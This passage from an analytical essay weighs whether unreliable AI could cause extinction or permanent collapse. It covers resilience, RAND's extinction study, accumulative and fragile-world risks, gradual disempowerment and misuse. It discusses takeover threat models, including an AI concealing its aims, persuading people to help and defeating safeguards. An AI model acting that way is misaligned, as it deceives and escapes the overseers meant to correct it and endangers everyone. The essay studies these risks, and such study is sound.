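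Mitigators accept that AI will fail but reject the second premise, because they think the damage can be limited. One objection is that limiting damage depends on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing harm can be harder than preventing it, or impossible when people have died. For example, anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes extremely precise work.

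They also argue that mitigation could spread out the times at which AI might fail, which would be bad if the damage grows ever faster the later the failure comes. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does 125 units on average.

But the result depends on the damage having no upper limit. If damage is capped at 100 units, the average in the second case is only 62.5. The authors recognise that climbing higher makes no difference once any fall would be fatal, although they suspect that AI could do things worse than killing everyone. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock, which make climbing safer and give the climber something to grab as she falls, could be a great idea.

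Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. Some think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the paper calls a dangerous gamble. Others expect people to learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The paper replies that if safety measures make one failure worse, they make each later failure worse too.

The most convincing version of holism concerns a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving it is obviously right because total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The authors agree, but they say the example works only because the later attacks will happen anyway. If those attacks weren't inevitable, the destruction of the village might lead the town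 to defend itself.

Arithmetically, that effect would not have to be large. The village's 2,000 deaths would be offset if they reduced the chance of the two later attacks by about half a percentage point. The puzzle therefore depends heavily on whether small disasters help prevent large ones.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that people can learn without letting small disasters happen, because preventing minor accidents teaches them how to prevent catastrophic ones. They also warn that an accident may teach little, because companies could dismiss it as a fixable glitch and a truly dangerous AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

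*AI Survival Stories* makes a related case for using accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful AI. In its example, a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. But development continues, and in 2040 a later system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to accept serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come, and Vredenburgh worries about using the victims merely as a means. The paper's authors replied that they want to make use of accidents that happen, not to cause or allow them.

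The third premise is probably the weakest, because safety measures differ so much. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human feedback arguably made them useful enough to sell, which fits the chalk example well. A pause doesn't fit it at all. When the abstract of *AI Safety* appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that it left out pausing, which they considered the central safety proposal. Another admitted that their own alignment methods were open to the paper's criticism.

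Business customers who adopted Anthropic's automatic check for AI agents seem to have offset only a small part of the added safety by giving the agents more work. This is only a weak objection to the third premise, because that premise is about how powerful AI becomes rather than how much work agents do.

### Planning to recover from failures

If no safeguard is perfect, people can also prepare for one to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor call for resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society takes precautions so that it suffers less damage from a failure and keeps working afterwards.

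The annual risk of an existential catastrophe is roughly the number of serious failures per year multiplied by the share that are unrecoverable. Suppose society A has one serious failure a century, and one in ten is unrecoverable. Its annual risk is 0.1 percent, which compounds to about 63 percent over 1,000 years. Society B fails 100 times as often, once a year, but only one failure in 100,000 is unrecoverable, so its risk over 1,000 years is about 1 percent.

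Society B would still be a terrible place to live if its failures killed many people. Nobody knows how to measure the share of failures that would be unrecoverable, so the example shows only that there are ways to lower the risk besides preventing failures.

Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful whatever happens with AI. These include early-warning systems, public reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and stronger democratic institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to use AI, for instance to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

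Other measures are more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition between AI companies, openly released models and several regulators instead of one, because they think concentrated control creates a single point of failure. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The disagreement is partly about which failure to prepare for. Spreading AI widely protects people if one company or government makes a terrible mistake, but makes it harder to withdraw every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

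*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later work by Narayanan and Kapoor, says that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, and that institutions should adapt quickly instead of relying on predictions or trying to prevent all harm. Their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues against responding to AI with extraordinary government powers and discusses ways to improve resilience without them. It acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

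*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It still finds that their policy conclusions may be right for a different reason, which is that defences must not slow down while attackers speed up.

Resilience has the same weaknesses as other safeguards. Emergency services and backups depend on fallible people, and Vredenburgh's banks show how a society can lose its ability to absorb shocks without noticing. People may also take larger risks when they expect to recover. But a society can recover from a failure that nobody foresaw. It can lose a great deal and rebuild imperfectly, as long as enough people survive with the means to do it.

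## What would turn a widespread failure into extinction or permanent collapse

Societies have survived terrible disasters. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within a few centuries. More than eight billion people now live in almost every climate, some of them on remote islands, and they don't all depend on the same machines. Anyone who thinks an AI accident could be existential therefore has to explain how a failure becomes enormous, why people would fail to stop it, and why the survivors would never recover.

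### The steps from a failure to a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the route from a failure to an existential catastrophe into steps:

1. A hazardous process involving AI begins.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
6. People fail to preserve or restore what they need.
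7. The loss becomes permanent.

Some routes skip a step, and several steps can happen at once, but each step needs its own evidence. The 2003 blackout is good evidence that failures can spread across a region in minutes, but not that people might be unable to restore power. Even a century without recovery would not prove that a collapse was permanent, because the survivors might still recover later.

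The permanent loss can take three forms. Everyone may die, or people may survive but permanently lose the ability to build a viable civilisation. In the third form, people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have no meaningful influence over the future and no way to regain it.

Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, but they show how the pieces fit together. If *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent losses after it, then

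existential risk = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without *C*).

As a made-up example, if there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe and a 1 percent chance that it then leads to permanent loss, the risk of permanent loss is 0.1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total risk is 2.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from cases without a catastrophe.

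Coordination is a weak point in both stopping a catastrophe and recovering from one. A country with engineers, fuel and spare parts may be unable to bring them together if its communications have failed, and this delays repair of the communications themselves. Response plans can also fail at the same time as the service they are meant to restore if both rely on the same AI model or data centre.

### What it would take to kill everyone

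In 2025 RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three researchers tried to refute their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a global collapse with survivors as extinction.

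| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too widely dispersed |
| Engineered pandemics | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | In principle | Someone would have to make huge amounts without being stopped |

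The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

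The team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause extinction. It would have to aim to cause extinction and control the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

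Vermeer's statement that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident" is the best support for the error-prevention premise in the case of extinction. Secretly producing a few hundred million tons of a greenhouse gas, for example, would take a long time, and opponents would try to stop it, so a system that left many serious errors unrepaired would probably fail at it.

But Vermeer thinks someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities. The RAND study supports the claim that a machine would have to pursue extinction deliberately to cause it, at least by the routes the team examined. It does not support the broader claim, made in the five-step argument, that nobody would build an existential risk by mistake.

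The study also covers only known threats. A system much more capable than people might discover others, although that possibility is not evidence that they exist. Threats could combine, too. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it would destroy many of the hospitals and laboratories they would need in a later pandemic.

### Whether something has to keep acting

Most accidents, such as a faulty trading program ruining a company, are not followed by attacks on the survivors. An AI also needs electricity, chips and repairs, so an accident that destroyed enough infrastructure would probably shut down the AI as well.

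In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a related argument about superintelligent AI. People mine the metals, build the data centres and maintain the power stations, so they are as essential to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. A superintelligent system would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity. A careless system might not, but it would depend on people just as much.

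However, an accident could start a process that continues after the AI has stopped. Pathogens reproduce without instructions, and the greenhouse gases in RAND's study remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

In the Late Devonian period, hundreds of millions of years ago, plants spread and diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction in which three quarters of all species disappeared. Richards and colleagues use this example to argue that superior intelligence is not what makes one species destroy another. It also contradicts any general claim that only something good at preventing errors can cause extinctions, because plants don't plan or correct anything. But people, unlike the species that died out, can study the atmosphere and build shelters.

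An accidental extinction would therefore need a process that sustains itself, reaches every community and moves faster than people can respond. An engineered disease that escaped from a laboratory could sustain itself, but it would have great difficulty reaching every isolated community. RAND's results make accidental extinction look very unlikely, though not impossible.

Richards and colleagues also describe points at which people could recognise a growing danger and intervene. An AI would need people until machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip factories and power plants. It could launch weapons of mass destruction only if governments gave it control of them, and it could expand its energy use only if somebody built more data centres. The essay dates from soon after ChatGPT's release, and its remarks about slow progress in robotics are now outdated, but people still work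 at every stage from mining to running data centres.

Checkpoints help only if people act when they reach them. Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons is a single conspicuous decision that others can oppose, but an economy becomes automated through millions of small decisions, most of them sensible for the people making them, possibly without anyone knowing which one matters most.

Richards and colleagues accept that AI could accidentally contribute to millions of deaths, for instance as part of an autonomous nuclear strike system. They think flawed systems are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause such accidents. They therefore disagree with people who fear an accidental catastrophe mostly about what would happen afterwards.

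### Whether survivors could rebuild

A small population can grow back if its members can find each other, feed themselves and raise children. How long this takes depends much more on the population's growth rate than on the number of survivors.

| Survivors | Years to reach 8 billion at 1% growth a year | At 0.1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 800,000 | 930 | 9,200 |

Having 160 times as many survivors shortens the wait by only about a third. For most of history the population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year, so the right-hand column may be more realistic until the survivors have modern medicine and farming. These figures assume that the survivors form one population. Five thousand people scattered across the world in groups of ten would have much worse prospects.

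Rebuilding technology is a separate problem. Survivors would start with advantages earlier societies lacked, including books, domesticated crops, and refined metal in the ruins. They would also know that electricity and vaccines are possible. Pessimists reply that people have used up much of the most accessible coal and oil, and that specialised skills could die with the people who have them. A rebuilt civilisation might also collapse again. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have about a 35 percent chance of recovering from ten in a row.

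Historical evidence supports optimism about recovery, but it may not apply to a global collapse. When an empire fell, its neighbours usually kept their farms, tools and trade, and some of them moved into its territory. After a global collapse there might be no such neighbours. Still, recovery would not require rebuilding today's institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki count as recovery any outcome that gives humanity enough capacity for a viable future, which makes a permanent collapse harder to bring about than a very long one.

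One recommendation is to prepare before a crisis, with independent backups, other ways to communicate, and procedures for working without AI. Exercises can test whether a hospital or city can work without AI, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if every hospital and city had the same problem.

### Small harms that wear down a society

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks debates about AI focus too much on sudden disasters. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent machine taking over the world. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes its permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

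Her main example is a "perfect storm" in 2040, in which AI systems manipulate people and flood public debate with falsehoods. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids and communications, and governments watch their citizens constantly. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

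In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust makes it hard to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The evidence for this chain becomes weaker toward the end.

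| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Surveillance silences people and weakens democracy | Kasirzadeh cites research on self-censorship and the use of spyware against opponents in Greece and Poland |
| An attack blacks out three continents | Nothing on this scale has happened; the 2003 blackout affected part of one continent |
| Markets crash | Automated trading made the 2010 flash crash worse, but prices mostly recovered within about half an hour |
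| The crisis leads to major wars | Economic crises have contributed to wars, but most do not lead to one |
| Civilisation cannot recover | No direct evidence |

The figures for jobs and wealth are part of the story, not forecasts. The trigger, a simultaneous attack on three continents, is also much larger than the theory requires. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down an already fragile society, but this attack would be a disaster even for a healthy one.

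She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19's global spread and its disruption of economies and supply chains. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global. But the pandemic did not destroy the societies it disrupted, so it is weak evidence that a global collapse would be permanent.

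Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she does not say how to set the critical thresholds, and without them we cannot tell whether a calm decade means that society is healthy or that it is close to collapse.

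If the accumulative theory is right, the error-prevention premise is about the wrong thing. No single system has to outwit humanity, because the harms come from many systems of varying quality, often with people misusing them. Mistakes by mediocre AI systems could add to the damage. The premise's defenders can still point out that nobody has shown that these harms would lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

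### How useful technology could make the world fragile

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, useful technologies could make society so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Society could become this fragile even if nobody attacks it. Manheim builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people may one day invent something that by default destroys their civilisation, but argues that no single invention needs to be that dangerous.

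Small risks add up across the parts of a system, as they do over time. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63 percent chance of failing that year. If each part has an equally reliable and independent backup, the chance falls to about 1 percent. So a complex system need not be fragile, but much depends on whether anyone pays for the backups.

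A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and the family could often borrow from neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised chips and software on distant servers. Companies do not always know what they depend on. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

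Companies also have a reason to spend too little on resilience, because a company can lose only what it has, even if its failure ruins many others. Moderate spending may even make the problem worse. If failures become rare but remain possible, people have more time to build complicated systems that depend on the weak point.

Manheim lists three conditions for these weaknesses to cause a large collapse. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, and failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up before anything goes wrong. Failures must also spread from one system to another or share a cause.

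The hypothesis would be wrong if new technology made every critical system more robust, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or if weaknesses became easy to find. Manheim admits that computer networks are already quite robust by design, and thinks the danger on modern farms is probably not yet critical.

AI could reduce this risk by finding hidden dependencies and proving that important software works correctly, which would undermine the assumption that weaknesses are hard to identify. But it could also increase the risk if everything else came to depend on it. If AI agents ran farms, warehouses and payments for thirty years, and the people who once did this work retired without training successors, a shared fault could stop all of these services at once. People would then have to relearn the work while food ran out.

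This is one of the more credible ways for an unreliable AI to cause a lasting collapse. The AI only has to work well enough for people to depend on it, and it needs no hostile aim or ability to survive the crisis. But a famine that kills billions is different from a permanent collapse, and Manheim's argument is much stronger on how large failures could become than on why people would never rebuild.

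### Losing control without a disaster

Humanity could also lose control of its future while everything seems to be working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Voters and consumers also influence these institutions deliberately, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

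In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers.

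Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, neither of which requires an AI to seize power or AIs to conspire. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, perhaps because governments pay everyone an income, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

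*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, spread across many agents, and variable in the competence involved. It models one route, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Checking each system for errors would not prevent this outcome, so much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

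Gradual disempowerment does need capable AI, because it depends on machines that can compete with people in almost every role. But machines could replace people because they cost less, even if they make more mistakes. For example, a job might cost $100 when a person does it and $5 when an AI does, with the person making a mistake 1 percent of the time and the AI 5 percent. If each mistake costs the company $1,000, the expected cost is $110 for the person and $55 for the AI, so the company will choose the AI. If each mistake costs $10,000, the person is cheaper, at $200 against $505. But if customers or the public bear most of that cost, the company may choose the AI anyway.

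The unreliability of AI systems gives people some protection, because people have bargaining power as long as those systems depend on them to catch the worst mistakes. AI could not permanently replace people in running society unless it could repair what it breaks. But AI systems could meet that condition by checking each other and recovering quickly, even if each still made more mistakes than a person.

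Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both underestimate resistance. He reads them as describing feedback loops that only make things worse and a society that drifts toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. They may also act on what they expect AI to do, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

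Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that a company or country that refuses to replace people will lose to those that replace them, and that economic power will weaken political resistance. This argument is more convincing for companies than for governments, which have often stopped businesses from doing profitable things, such as employing young children. But a government that fears falling behind a military rival may be less willing to limit AI.

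If Jedlička is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but he expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. That conflict might lead to better rules, or it might cause the kind of breakdown Kasirzadeh describes.

Permanent disempowerment sets a lower bar than extinction in one respect, because nothing has to reach and kill every isolated community. But people often delegate decisions and later take them back, so delegation becomes an existential catastrophe only when they have lost every realistic way to do that. How much influence humanity must lose for this to count as an existential catastrophe is partly a moral question, especially if people remain safe and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment, which is worrying but does not show that it is irreversible.

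### People who misuse an unreliable system

The conclusion of the five-step argument covers only accidents, but step 3, the error-prevention premise, is not limited to them. If that premise is true, it should also hold when a malicious person uses the system.

A person can supply much of what an unreliable AI lacks. Of the four things on RAND's list, a human attacker can provide the objective, recruit helpers, and perhaps get access to the equipment needed. The attacker can also discard the AI's bad answers, so errors matter less than they would for an AI acting alone. But an attacker who lacks expertise may not be able to tell which answers are good.

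Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks biological weapons and cyberattacks as the most worrying AI-enhanced weapons in the near term. Both depend heavily on software and can do great damage, and AI may make them available to more people. The report places other weapons, such as autonomous drones, later in its timeline.

Misuse can also turn into an accident. In 2017, attackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. Someone who used an unreliable AI to design a weapon might likewise cause far more harm than they intended. An AI that was better at preventing errors might have limited the damage to what the attacker planned.

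Extinction would still be very hard to cause. Few people want everyone dead, and those who do would have to reach the same isolated communities that limit a pandemic in RAND's study. Defenders can also prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on exercises built around a "viral uplift" scenario, proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, more intelligence work, and monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread.

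Misuse of AI seems more likely to lead to permanent disempowerment than to extinction, because far more people want power than want humanity to die out. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI could replace many of them. An automated police force might keep a ruler in power even if it arrested the wrong people every day, because it could still obey orders. Its mistakes would give opponents chances to resist, but only opponents with enough money, organisation and freedom could take them.
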